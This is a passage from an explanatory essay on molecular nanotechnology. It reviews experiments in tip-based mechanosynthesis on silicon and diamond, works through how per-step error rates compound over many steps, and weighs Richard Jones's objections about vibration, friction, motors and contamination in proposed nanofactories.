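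Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham set out in 2008 to test such predictions experimentally, but never got as far as placing carbon. In ten months the group obtained only a few poorly resolved atomic force microscope images of the diamond surface, and without clear images an experimenter cannot tell whether a reaction has worked. Moriarty later attributed much of the trouble to the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface, which coats it with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200 °C routinely gives large, flat, clean areas.

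The group had more success after switching to silicon. Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)* describes Moriarty's team using force to manipulate pairs of silicon atoms. This showed control over covalently bonded atoms but added nothing to the surface. Research on diamond declined around the same time. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the few chemists in the field, dates the last diamond mechanosynthesis paper of that period to 2011.

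Nobody got as far as trying the chemistry of carbon on diamond, so this episode is not evidence against it. It does show that a plan can look complete on a computer and still fail at a step as mundane as cleaning a tip.

### Turning the microscope around

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp metal tip, and the last few atoms of the tip do both the imaging and the chemistry. Experimenters seldom know exactly which atoms these are or how they are arranged, and any contact with the surface can rearrange them. This matters little for sliding xenon atoms around, but in a chemical reaction the tip atoms are one of the reactants, and experimenters who don't know what they are cannot expect to get the same reaction twice.

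CBN's solution, which it calls inverted-mode STM, is to swap the roles of tip and surface. The moving part of the microscope carries a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating the pyramid to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts its point, leaving a clean, flat terrace of crystal, tens of nanometres across, on which to build. Opposite the pyramid is a flat piece of silicon with tool molecules scattered thinly over it. When the terrace passes over an upright molecule, the current flows through the molecule because it is the sharpest thing in the gap. The molecule therefore acts as the tip, and the resulting image shows the terrace.

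The tool has a cage shaped like the smallest unit of the diamond lattice, with a germanium atom at the top. Three short legs fasten the cage to the silicon below. A pair of carbon atoms rises from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair to keep it from reacting too soon. To uncap a tool, the experimenters raise the voltage to around 4 volts, and the image changes abruptly as the iodine comes off. Ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, produces the same change in the image, which is good evidence that the iodine has gone.

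This arrangement largely solves the problem of the unknown tip. Chemists make the tool in flasks and check its structure by standard methods before it is used in the microscope. The experimenters can see the building site in atomic detail. After a reaction, they can move sideways to an unused molecule and use it to inspect the same site, which is like changing to a new, identical tip. The arrangement also partly answers the National Research Council committee's worry about where the first precise tools would come from, since ordinary synthesis is good enough for a tool of a few dozen atoms.

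The tools vary somewhat in use, however. Many molecules seem to land in the wrong orientation or break up on arrival. These mostly sit too low for the flat terrace to reach, so the experimenters can usually avoid them. When hydrogen covers the terrace, only some of the standing molecules give good images, and Barrera and colleagues do not know why. They also report that some molecules "break" during use, meaning only that the image suddenly fades into the noise.

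Before the company settled on heated pyramids, it tried to shape silicon tips inside the microscope by pressing them into the surface at high voltage. Getting a usable crystal face that way took anywhere from a few hours to a month. The pyramids can be cleaned and reused at least a dozen times.

### Removing hydrogen

In 2005 Moriarty complained that nobody had mechanically pulled a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Barrera and colleagues later did the equivalent on silicon. They coated the terrace with hydrogen, chose a target atom and lined up an uncapped tool with it. They set the voltage to zero so that no current flowed, brought the tool 200 picometres closer, withdrew it and took an image. If nothing had changed, they tried again 50 picometres deeper. In the example they describe most fully, the image changed after the tool moved 350 picometres closer. A bright spot appeared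 where the silicon atom now had a dangling bond, and images taken with the tool also looked different because its end now carried a hydrogen atom.

The zero voltage shows that the movement of the tool was sufficient in this experiment. The experiment by Hla and colleagues that Richard Jones cited against Smalley needed electrons from the tip as well as pushing.

Barrera and colleagues report that 27 of 28 trials removed exactly one hydrogen atom. This often-repeated figure includes trials that removed the wrong atom. According to the paper's supplement, the tool took the intended atom in 20 trials and a different one in seven, so it hit its target 71 per cent of the time. The team then tried to remove a second hydrogen atom across from the first, to make a matched pair of dangling bonds. All 24 attempts removed a single atom, and 21 produced the intended pair. At these rates, both steps would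 go as planned on an untouched surface about 62 per cent of the time. These were early tests, and some of the misses may be correctable, since scanning over a dangling bond can switch it from one silicon atom to its partner.

In the one outright failure, the tool broke between two approaches, the next approach went too deep, and hydrogen came off a large area. The experimenters had to coat the terrace again, a procedure that starts by heating the silicon to 1,200 °C and would have destroyed anything already built there.

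### Placing carbon

Adding atoms is the more important test, because a factory has to build things. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same germanium tool to place pairs of carbon atoms.

Silicon atoms on this kind of surface pair up, and the pairs form long parallel rows with troughs between them. Cowie and colleagues started with a hydrogen-covered terrace and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving two dangling bonds. They uncapped a tool some distance away, so that the iodine would not land on the site, and then centred it on the dangling bonds. With the voltage at zero, they moved the tool closer in steps of 50 picometres until the image changed.

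Their simulations suggest what happens in between. One end of the carbon pair bonds to a silicon atom as the tool approaches. When the tool retracts, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, which leaves the pair standing on the surface with a reactive end. The pair then tips over and bonds to the silicon atom on the other side, bridging the trough.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The group repeated it at nine sites to draw an X with 18 carbon atoms. At 93 per cent per site, the chance of nine successes in a row is about 52 per cent.

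Cowie and colleagues also built upwards from carbon already in place. They brought a second uncapped tool to a carbon pair bridging a trough, and the tool's carbon bonded to it. As the tool withdrew, the growing chain partly detached from the silicon, took the new carbon pair from the tool and settled back across the trough as a chain of four carbon atoms. Nobody had reported this structure before. In a reaction like this one, the design depends both on where the machine holds the atoms and on how they rearrange themselves after the tool releases them.

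The longest sequence for which the group reports figures built two such chains side by side. Once the first carbon pair was in place, adding a second pair next to it succeeded in 71 of 73 attempts (97 per cent). Extending one pair to four carbons succeeded in 45 of 49 attempts (92 per cent), and extending the other in 27 of 32 (84 per cent). Multiplying these three rates by the rate for placing the first pair gives about a 70 per cent chance of placing all eight carbon atoms on two prepared sites without a mistake.

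The last figure may be an early sign that crowded sites are harder. The decline could also be chance, because the samples are small and the true rate for the last step could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 93 per cent. But the same wrong product appeared repeatedly in that step and in no other. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the new carbon sometimes bonds to the neighbouring finished chain, either as it approaches or as it settles.

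The whole sequence had 24 failures in 351 attempts. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of leaving its carbon. Eleven gave one-off results that the group could not explain. The tool seems to have torn a silicon atom out of the surface only once, which is striking because the company calculated that the bond that should break and the one most likely to break instead differ in strength by about 1 per cent.

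The microscope shows bumps and hollows rather than chemical elements, so the new features have to be identified as carbon indirectly. The evidence for the carbon pair is good. Its image matches a simulated one, and the tool's own image changes in the same way each time. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, also made what appears to be the same structure by a different method. They put acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon and stripped off the hydrogen with electrons from a microscope tip. The result could be switched between three arrangements but never back into acetylene, as expected of a bare carbon pair. There is no such independent evidence for the four-carbon chain, which is identified only from the tool's behaviour and from simulation. The simulated image contains a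 dark line that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

### Bare silicon and a better tool

The high success rates for carbon depended on the hydrogen coating. The company's *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports using the same germanium tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom has a free bond. Only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 per cent, left carbon on the surface. In many of the others, the tool pulled out a silicon atom instead. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three arrangements. The group found that it could not aim for a particular structure over more than about five steps. This is unsurprising, because at a 54 per cent success rate the chance of five successes in a row is about one in twenty.

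The same tool and the same simple up-and-down motion worked about half the time on one surface and 93 per cent of the time on another. The hydrogen blocked the unwanted reactions, and the two uncovered atoms left only one good site for the carbon.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left carbon behind. The group used it to cut an L-shaped hollow by removing about ten silicon atoms one after another.

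This may be the company's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to design a larger set of tools, because the chemists had a hypothesis about which bond was too weak, changed the molecule accordingly, and got the outcome they wanted. However, a tool that fails 1 per cent of the time would often succeed 100 times in a row, and the run of 100 successes does not rule out a failure rate as high as 3 per cent. A success also means only that the tool removed silicon, and it sometimes knocked a neighbouring silicon atom loose as well and left it on the surface. In one such case the experimenters found the stray atom, removed it with another tool and obtained the pattern they had planned.

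### Conditions and checks

All of these experiments took place in an ultra-high vacuum, at less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, and nearly all at about 4 kelvin. The cold keeps the molecules still and prevents unwanted reactions. The trials at 77 kelvin show that removing silicon does not require such extreme cold, but the company has not published comparable figures for placing carbon at that temperature. It is also unclear how the tools would behave at room temperature, where much of the older theory assumed they would work.

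Only the transfer of atoms is purely mechanical. Voltage removed the iodine caps, and in the carbon experiments it also prepared the sites. The hydrogen experiments show that mechanical force could prepare sites too, though less accurately so far.

Each tool works once. After it has given up its carbon or picked up an atom, the experimenters move to another molecule. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes a cycle in which tools are recharged and reused, but CBN has not shown that step. There are enough fresh molecules for laboratory work, but a factory would need to recharge its tools or receive a new one for every operation.

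The evidence also comes from a single company, which has filed patents on the work and hopes to sell the technology. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund it. The company treats its data as intellectual property but invites academics to ask for what they need. The hydrogen paper was still under review at a journal in June, when Thanabalasingam (2026) presented the method to Canadian physicists in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*. The results are detailed and include the failures, and none of these facts is a reason to disbelieve them. However, no second laboratory has yet reported trying the method with its own pyramids and molecules. Such an attempt would show how much depends on skills that the papers do not convey.

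Public reaction has been limited and mostly friendly. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* on the engineering site Hackaday, described the carbon work as another step towards advanced nanotechnology but not yet a molecular assembler. The most detailed commentary is Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written for people interested in cryonics, the preservation of the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Many of them have long counted on molecular machines to do the reviving, but the article is restrained and lists recharging, automation, parallel operation and independent replication as still to be shown.

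### How errors add up

A success rate of 93 per cent is good by the standards of most chemists, but it is far too low for a long construction job. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 93 per cent, the chance that every step succeeds is 48 per cent for ten steps and about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,400, for a hundred.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
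|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.2% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

One response is to look for better reactions, and the redesigned silicon tool shows that large improvements are possible. But the parts in Drexler's designs have thousands or millions of atoms. A part made in a million steps would need an error rate below one in a million per step to have a 50% chance of coming out right, and an experiment with a few hundred trials can't establish a rate that low.

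The other response is to check each step and repair the failures. Suppose that the operators notice every failure and that each one leaves the site fit for another attempt. If they allow up to three attempts per step, the probability that all three fail is 0.07³, or about 0.03 per cent. All hundred steps would then succeed about 97 per cent of the time, and the job would take only about 108 attempts on average instead of 100.

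In practice, some failures will go unnoticed and others will do lasting damage. Let r be the share of failures that are repairable, meaning that the operators can both detect and undo them. A step ends well if it succeeds at once, with probability p, or if it fails repairably and a later attempt ends well. The chance s that a step ends well is therefore s = p + (1 − p)rs, which gives s = p / (1 − (1 − p)r). If p is 93 per cent and nine failures in ten are repairable, all of a hundred steps end well about 47 per cent of the time. If 99 failures in a hundred are repairable, they do so about 93 per cent of the time. For an even chance of completing a million steps, no more than about one failure in 100,000 could be beyond repair.

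Repair can therefore make up for a mediocre success rate, but only if almost every kind of failure has a remedy. CBN's operators have already removed a stray silicon atom and moved a dangling bond to the neighbouring atom. MacLean and colleagues suggest that their voltage pulses could correct a carbon pair that has settled in the wrong arrangement. When a tool takes a hydrogen atom by mistake, the remedy would be to put one back, which Huff and colleagues did in 2017 with a different kind of probe. There is no published remedy yet for a missing silicon atom, or for the wrong carbon product that recurs when two chains stand side by side. The eleven unexplained failures are more worrying than their number suggests, because nobody can design repairs for them until the damage is identified.

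Inspection is also difficult. The microscope passes a current through whatever it images, and dangling bonds sometimes hop to the next atom during a scan. Blue and colleagues saw a row of silicon atoms rearrange during imaging. The carbon structures are sturdier and lasted through days or weeks of scanning. But all these structures are flat or nearly flat, with every atom visible. In a solid block, each new layer would cover the one below, so the operators would have to find and fix any mistake before building over it.

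A builder may also be able to avoid long sequences by making small parts separately and joining them together. At a 93 per cent success rate per step, a part that takes ten steps comes out right about half the time, so the builder could make about twice as many as needed and discard the bad ones. Freitas and Merkle hoped to use ready-made molecular parts in this way. It requires a machine that can pick up a finished part and attach it somewhere else, and CBN has not published anything of that kind.

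### What remains of Smalley's objection

These experiments refute Smalley's fingers argument. CBN's tool needed no extra arms to hold the neighbouring atoms, because their own bonds kept them in place. On a prepared surface, the germanium tool released its carbon more than nine times in ten. Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems in these systems, which seems right. The bare-silicon results show that these problems are still real, and a tool that isn't matched to its site may well keep its carbon or pull off a piece of the workpiece.

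The experiments also bear on his later and better argument, that only something like an enzyme, working in a liquid, could guide a reaction to the intended result. On bare silicon, the reaction did have several outcomes, but on the prepared surface, a hydrogen coating and two well-placed dangling bonds were enough to guide it in a vacuum, without an enzyme.

His question about how a machine would detect a damaged tool also has a partial answer. A tool's image depends on whether its end carries iodine, hydrogen, silicon or nothing, so the operators can usually tell what state the tool is in.

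The experiments do little to refute his guess that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would ever work reliably. The list now has four operations: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon, and joining a carbon pair to one already there. Conference abstracts that Biostasis cites suggest that the company is working next on carbon pairs with hydrogen attached. Their two ends differ, so the machine would have to control their orientation. This would be a useful addition, but the list would still be short, and every operation so far involves a silicon surface. Diamond, the material for which Drexler, Freitas and Merkle did most of their calculations, remains untested. A chain of four carbon atoms lying across a trough is also far from a stiff solid, in which each carbon atom bonds to four neighbours.

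The list also lacks any reaction that makes or recharges a tool. Chemists made every tool in these experiments by ordinary synthesis, but a factory meant to build another factory would have to make its own tools.

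## Would the machines run? Vibration, friction, surfaces and motors

Even if chemists found enough new reactions for a machine to build any small, rigid part, a factory would still need those parts to turn, slide and push for months without jamming, overheating or changing shape. Nobody has yet made a gear or a motor by mechanosynthesis, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations and measurements on simpler objects.

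Richard Jones, who thought Smalley's chemical argument was wrong, had more serious doubts about the machinery. Soon after the Nottingham debate of 2005 he published *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, which lists weak points and the research that would test each one. One challenge is how to get there from present technology. The other five are about whether the machines would run: heat makes parts vibrate, small parts may rearrange at their surfaces, friction wastes energy, nobody has designed a motor in detail, and the interior must stay clean while material comes in. Jones compared the list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject it but award $2 million for preliminary studies.

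### Thermal vibration

An arm holding a tool behaves like a spring. Its stiffness, kₛ, is the force it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance, in newtons per metre (N/m). A spring pushed aside by a distance x stores energy ½kₛx², and heat at temperature T supplies an average of ½kT to such a motion, k again being Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the typical position error:

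σ = √(kT / kₛ)

Freitas gives the same formula for nanoscale components in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), following Drexler. It produces these errors:

| Stiffness | 300 K (room temperature) | 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 4 K (liquid helium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | 0.10 nm | 0.023 nm |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 0.010 nm | 0.002 nm |

A stiffness of 0.1 N/m is nearer to that of soft biological material. At room temperature, a part that soft typically strays by more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond (0.15 nm), so it could not reliably reach one atom rather than its neighbour. Drexler therefore wants stiff materials. He calculated that a diamondoid arm 100 nm tall and 30 nm wide would keep its tip steady to within a modest fraction of an atom's width at room temperature.

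Cooling also reduces the error, but the error falls only with the square root of the temperature, and quantum motion keeps it from vanishing near absolute zero. Cooling also takes a lot of energy at very low temperatures. Moving one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K takes at least 74 joules of work, compared with about 3 joules from 77 K.

A positioning error smaller than an atom can still be too large. With a stiffness of 10 N/m at room temperature, the tip is off by more than half a bond length along a given direction about one time in 6,500. If that were enough to start the wrong reaction, the error rate would be far too high for a part with a million atoms. Doubling the stiffness cuts the chance of such a displacement to about one in 11 million.

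Freitas and Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that what matters is the stiffness of the whole loop from the tool through the machine to the workpiece. Springs joined end to end are, together, softer than the softest of them. Drexler estimated the sideways stiffness of one hydrogen-removing tool at only 6 N/m. On an arm of 25 N/m, the combined stiffness would be about 4.8 N/m and the error 0.029 nanometres. Drexler's braced version of the tool, at 65 N/m, would reduce the error on the same arm to 0.015 nanometres.

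Jones accepted this kind of calculation for the tip of an arm but doubted that it was enough, because a machine has many moving parts and each one shifts relative to the next. He noted that simulated machines wobbled visibly even though the software had pinned them at fixed points, and that real mountings would wobble too. He asked for simulations of fairly complex machines in which everything vibrates, including the mountings.

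Freitas and Merkle adopted that request in the Nanofactory Collaboration's list of open problems, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, which they last revised in September 2024. So the objection is answered for a single stiff arm but still open for a machine with many parts. It is probably not the worst problem. Jacob Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, which covers the first five chapters of *Nanosystems*, found the treatment of position errors mostly sound and concluded that friction was the main concern.

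### Parts that rearrange themselves

Atoms at the surface of a freshly cut crystal have unused bonds and often settle into a new arrangement, such as the paired rows on CBN's silicon. Jones pointed out that designers had drawn their gears and bearings with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and none is bent too far. Small parts have a lot of surface for their size, and many of the designs contain strained bonds. Jones cited evidence that some small diamond clusters acquire a coat of graphite-like carbon.

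A part doesn't have to be in its most stable state to be useful. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but a high energy barrier keeps it from changing. How long a part lasts depends on the height of this barrier at its weakest spot. If the atoms there have 10¹³ chances a second to rearrange, roughly the rate at which atoms vibrate, then a part with a barrier of 1 electronvolt lasts less than two hours on average at 300 K, and one with a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts lasts about 50,000 years.

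If each of the 5 × 10¹⁵ devices in Drexler's three-hour factory had one such spot, an average wait of 50,000 years would still mean about 3,000 failures every second. With a barrier of 2 electronvolts, the factory would lose about one device a day. At 400 K, the average wait for the 1.5-electronvolt barrier drops from 50,000 years to nine days, so a machine that is stable at rest might fail once friction had warmed it.

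Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that most nanodiamond crystals do not turn to graphite if their surfaces are properly passivated, meaning that hydrogen or other atoms occupy the spare bonds. They seem to be right for simple shapes. Adamantane, a hydrogen-covered cage of ten carbon atoms much like the one in CBN's tools, melts at about 270 °C and recrystallises without becoming graphite.

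But adamantane has almost no strain, while a bearing sleeve is a sheet of atoms bent into a ring. A supporter cited the simulations in which carbon pairs stayed where a tool had put them on diamond. Jones welcomed the work but answered that it tested only one building step. He wanted to know whether the finished gears, and all the half-built stages before them, would hold their shape.

The 2024 list from the Nanofactory Collaboration still includes this question. In it, Freitas and Merkle agree that simple mechanical models of molecules cannot settle the question, and they ask for calculations with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. They also suggest that designers could tolerate some rearrangements, such as a predictable one in the handle of a tool. The objection has been answered for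 compact pieces covered in hydrogen, but it remains open for strained rings, thin teeth and other shapes that a machine is likely to need. If the objection holds for these shapes, designers would have fewer usable parts, though not necessarily none.

### Friction in a single bearing

At this scale, the surface of a solid is a regular pattern of bumps and hollows. If two surfaces have matching patterns, all the bumps must climb out of their hollows at once, so it takes a large force to start the surfaces sliding. If the patterns don't match, some bumps climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel.

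Drexler used this effect in a bearing of 206 atoms, which Freitas describes in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. The pattern on the shaft repeats six times around the circle and the pattern on the ring repeats 14 times, so the combined pattern repeats 42 times in each turn and the remaining barriers are low. Experiments have since confirmed the principle. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle cited superlubricity, the very low friction that researchers had observed between mismatched surfaces such as misaligned sheets of graphite.

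Low barriers do not eliminate friction, because a moving surface also disturbs the vibrations of the atoms around it and loses energy to them as heat. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, estimated this drag from simulations at 300 K. The random jostling that makes an idle shaft jitter also slows a turning one, so they could calculate the drag from the jitter. They compared one carbon nanotube turning inside another with a hypothetical joint of similar size, whose axle consists of single acetylenic bonds (the straight, stiff links found in acetylene) in a diamondoid housing. The hypothetical joint had a drag coefficient of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s, and the coefficient for the nanotubes was 120 times larger.

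The heat a bearing produces is its drag coefficient times the square of its speed of rotation. At a billion turns a second, the acetylenic joint would give off about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts and the nanotubes about 10⁻¹³ watts. At a million turns a second, both would give off a million times less. Neither loss looks large enough to stop a single bearing from working, and the large difference between the two suggests that good design can greatly reduce drag.

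Jones compared Drexler's friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations of sliding diamond surfaces that Harrison and colleagues published in 1992, and found the estimates much too low. Nanotubes are among the best bearings studied at this scale, yet their friction also appears to be orders of magnitude higher than Drexler estimated. This comparison is rough because published friction estimates for rotating nanotubes have differed by up to eight orders of magnitude. Later simulations, using several methods with consistent settings, agreed to within about a factor of ten.

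How much friction matters depends on how hard the machine is run. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives Drexler's example of a pair of gears that fills 17 cubic nanometres and transmits a nanowatt with 99.997 per cent efficiency. If the losses were 100 times greater, the gears would still be 99.7 per cent efficient. But the gears are so small that, even at Drexler's efficiency, a cubic centimetre packed with them at full power would produce about 1.8 megawatts of heat. The cooling system in *Nanosystems* removes about 100 kilowatts from that volume, so gears running at full power could fill about one-eighteenth of the space. With 100 times the friction, they could fill one part in 1,800.

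A designer can avoid much of this by running the machinery slowly. When drag is proportional to speed, a machine running at a tenth of the speed produces a hundredth of the heat. It also does a tenth of the work in the same time, which may be too slow for a plan with a deadline.

Freitas expects that the surfaces of a well-designed molecular bearing would not wear, so it would last until something like radiation damaged it. Ordinary diamond does wear, even against diamond. *Tribology*, a short commentary from 2011, describes how protruding atoms on two diamond surfaces pull one another off during polishing and leave a disordered layer of carbon. Physics World's *Nanoscale friction*, a 2009 news report, notes that the surfaces of tiny devices can wear out quickly or stick together on contact. These findings do not apply directly to Drexler's surfaces, which would have no protruding atoms and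 every bond occupied, but they do show what might happen if a part had a misplaced atom.

### Friction in a whole machine

An estimate of the drag on one bearing in a rigid housing omits much of what happens in a machine. Real housings flex, and the moving part shakes them. The vibrations travel into the next component, pass through joints where parts touch, and end up as heat. A stiff arm also helps less if the workpiece sways on its own mounting. Critics of *Nanosystems* argue that the book deals mainly with isolated components and their contacts, and that noise and energy loss look much worse once the whole structure moves together.

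Jones argued that machines lose energy to random vibration because chemical bonds behave only approximately like perfect springs. The further a machine stretches its bonds, the more energy leaks out of the driven motion. If the bonds were perfect springs, the intended motion could continue without causing other vibrations. He thought at least one simulation by Drexler's supporters showed the leak clearly.

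Freitas and Merkle accept the mechanism. They write in the Nanofactory Collaboration's list that it appears possible to separate the wanted motions from the wasteful ones well enough for efficiencies above 99 per cent. They also ask for simulations to establish the scale of the problem, so the 99 per cent is closer to a target than a result. Even if every stage were 99 per cent efficient, power passing through 50 stages in a row would lose about 40 per cent.

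Drexler's mechanical computers would calculate by sliding tiny rods that block or release one another. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, people who studied such devices kept finding energy losses that Drexler had not counted. Mark Friedenbach, who commented on the review, replied that these losses need not carry over to gearboxes and motors. Rintamaki answered that friction in molecular machines is still too poorly understood to know whether they would.

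Michael Vassar, a supporter who replied to Jones point by point, expected friction to slow the machines by perhaps a factor of two or three. That looks optimistic, because estimates for even a single bearing have differed so widely. Friction is the most damaging of Jones's objections, though it undermines Drexler's figures for speed, power and compactness more than the claim that such machines could run at all. It matters most for plans that assume those figures.

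### A motor, or a way to do without one

*Nanosystems* describes an electric motor only in outline. It works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. A rotor picks up electric charge at one electrode, an electric field pulls the charge round, and the rotor drops it at the other electrode. The charging depends on using materials that hold their electrons with different strengths. The electrons cross a small gap between the materials by quantum tunnelling, so the surfaces need not touch and stick.

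Jones called the design very ingenious but found more difficulties the longer he thought about building it. Nobody had specified the materials, and metals, the obvious choice for electrodes, tend to have unstable surfaces. The current would also be hard to keep steady, because tunnelling current typically changes about tenfold when the gap changes by 0.1 nanometres. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 N/m allows a wobble of 0.02 nanometres, which would change the current by more than half.

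Drexler covered the motor's energy losses, start-up and speed control in the book. But Rintamaki points out that Drexler neglected electrical resistance and friction in his most striking figure for electrical machinery, a power density of more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre. The Nanofactory Collaboration still lists a detailed motor design as something it needs, and suggests using conducting forms of graphene or doped diamond instead of metals.

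The motor is an open problem, but solving it may not be essential. Vassar pointed out that pistons could carry force into the machinery from outside, where ordinary motors work. Drexler had considered something similar for simpler early systems, with sound waves supplying both power and control. This could work for a desktop factory, but it would be much harder for a machine that had to travel on its own.

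### Keeping the inside clean

A reactive tool tip will react with almost anything that touches it. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that in a typical ultra-high vacuum a stray molecule would hit an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds. Small enclosures help a great deal, because at the same pressure a sealed box of 10,000 cubic micrometres holds about a third of a molecule on average.

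But a factory cannot stay sealed, because material has to come in and products have to go out. Jones remarked that, as anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows, the trouble starts where it connects to the outside world. Drexler's supporters point to the pumps in cell membranes, which admit some substances and exclude others. Jones replied that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they make mistakes. A calcium pump can let some sodium through without harming the cell, but one molecule of water or oxygen might ruin a tool.

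He asked for a rigid valve that would exclude them with 100 per cent efficiency. No valve could do this, as he acknowledged when a reader proposed one, because the energy needed to remove a contaminant grows with the logarithm of the purity and becomes infinite at perfect purity. But logarithmic growth is slow, so very high purity can take little energy. Pushing a molecule out against a 10¹⁵-fold difference in concentration takes at least 0.9 electronvolts, less than the energy of most chemical bonds.

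Drexler, Freitas and Merkle propose to purify the feedstock in stages, by passing it through a series of binding sites that each favour the right molecule. If each stage let through one contaminant molecule in a thousand, five stages would let through one in 10¹⁵. Supplying a kilogram of carbon takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules of acetylene. If the feedstock also contained 1 per cent as many contaminant molecules, about 250 million would get inside, or one for every 20 million devices. That would be tolerable, but the estimate assumes that the stages fail independently. A contaminant shaped much like acetylene might pass through every stage, and others might leak in around the seals.

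In one design from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the assembler sits in a tiny chamber of n-octane, an oily solvent, with acetylene dissolved in it. A receiving chamber catches each acetylene molecule with a covalent bond before the machine moves it further in. The operators choose what surrounds the machine, which makes its environment far easier to handle than blood or seawater. Nobody has yet designed a complete pump down to the individual atoms, and Freitas and Merkle still list one as needed.

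For a factory with a purified supply, this objection is unresolved, but it looks like a hard engineering problem rather than a barrier set by physics. The objection is damaging for machines meant to gather their own materials outdoors. Freitas and Merkle answer that such machines would keep their gears in sealed housings, as many ordinary products do. This may be enough for a device that only has to move about, but one that also builds things from whatever it finds has to open the housing to an unpurified mixture.

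### Machines that use the jostling

Jones proposes using the conditions at this scale, as cells do, instead of working against them. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he listed three that affect small objects in water at ordinary temperatures: liquids behave as if they were very thick, surfaces stick strongly, and surrounding molecules constantly bombard the objects, causing Brownian motion. A miniature submarine would be jostled about until it stuck to the first surface it met. In cells, stickiness lets parts assemble themselves, and random motion brings molecules to where they are needed.

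A soft machine can also turn random motion into directed motion. If collisions with surrounding molecules push a molecule back and forth along a track, and it changes shape after each forward step so that it can't easily slip back, it will advance on average. The shape change has to consume fuel, because otherwise the collisions would reverse it as often as they caused it. Such a machine doesn't need precise bearings, and a position error of 0.2 nanometres may do it no harm, because it relies on being flexible.

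Freitas and Merkle replied that rigid motors do not need thermal noise to work. This is true, and Jones did not claim that rigid machines break any physical law. He argued in Physics World that they are poorly suited to the nanoscale and were the approach least likely to deliver results. His main reason was that billions of years of evolution have adapted life closely to physics at this scale, so engineers should not expect to improve on life's designs easily.

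The argument is strong for machines that work in water but much weaker for a cold, dry factory, where no liquid bombards the parts. Life never evolved in that environment, and evolution can produce only designs whose intermediate stages survive and reproduce, so the absence of diamond gears in nature is weak evidence that they would fail.

The soft approach has far more experimental support. Jones, defending his list, said he had sifted through more than 500 papers on DNA nanotechnology, whose researchers had found money where they could, while Drexler's programme had produced only a handful. Freitas and Merkle answered a similar complaint by saying that nobody had yet done intense research on diamondoid machinery. Both points are fair, and together they explain why so many of the questions Jones asked in 2005 were still on the supporters' own list in 2024.

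## From one tool to a factory: speed, heat and self-replication

The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues drew has 18 atoms, and a kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10²⁵. Closing that gap depends on how many tools work at once and how fast each one works, so better reactions and smoother bearings would not be enough.

To build a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds, Drexler's factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each performing a million operations a second. The last claim in Open Philanthropy's list from *Nanosystems* is that production systems could double the capital stock in the same time, which would mean a factory could build a second factory in less than three hours. The rest depends on this claim, because there is no other obvious way to get 5 × 10¹⁵ devices.

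### One microscope

The main CBN papers give no time per placement, so we assume that one microscope places one pair of carbon atoms an hour. In that hour the operators have to uncap a tool, line it up, move it closer in small steps, taking an image after each, and inspect the result with a second tool.

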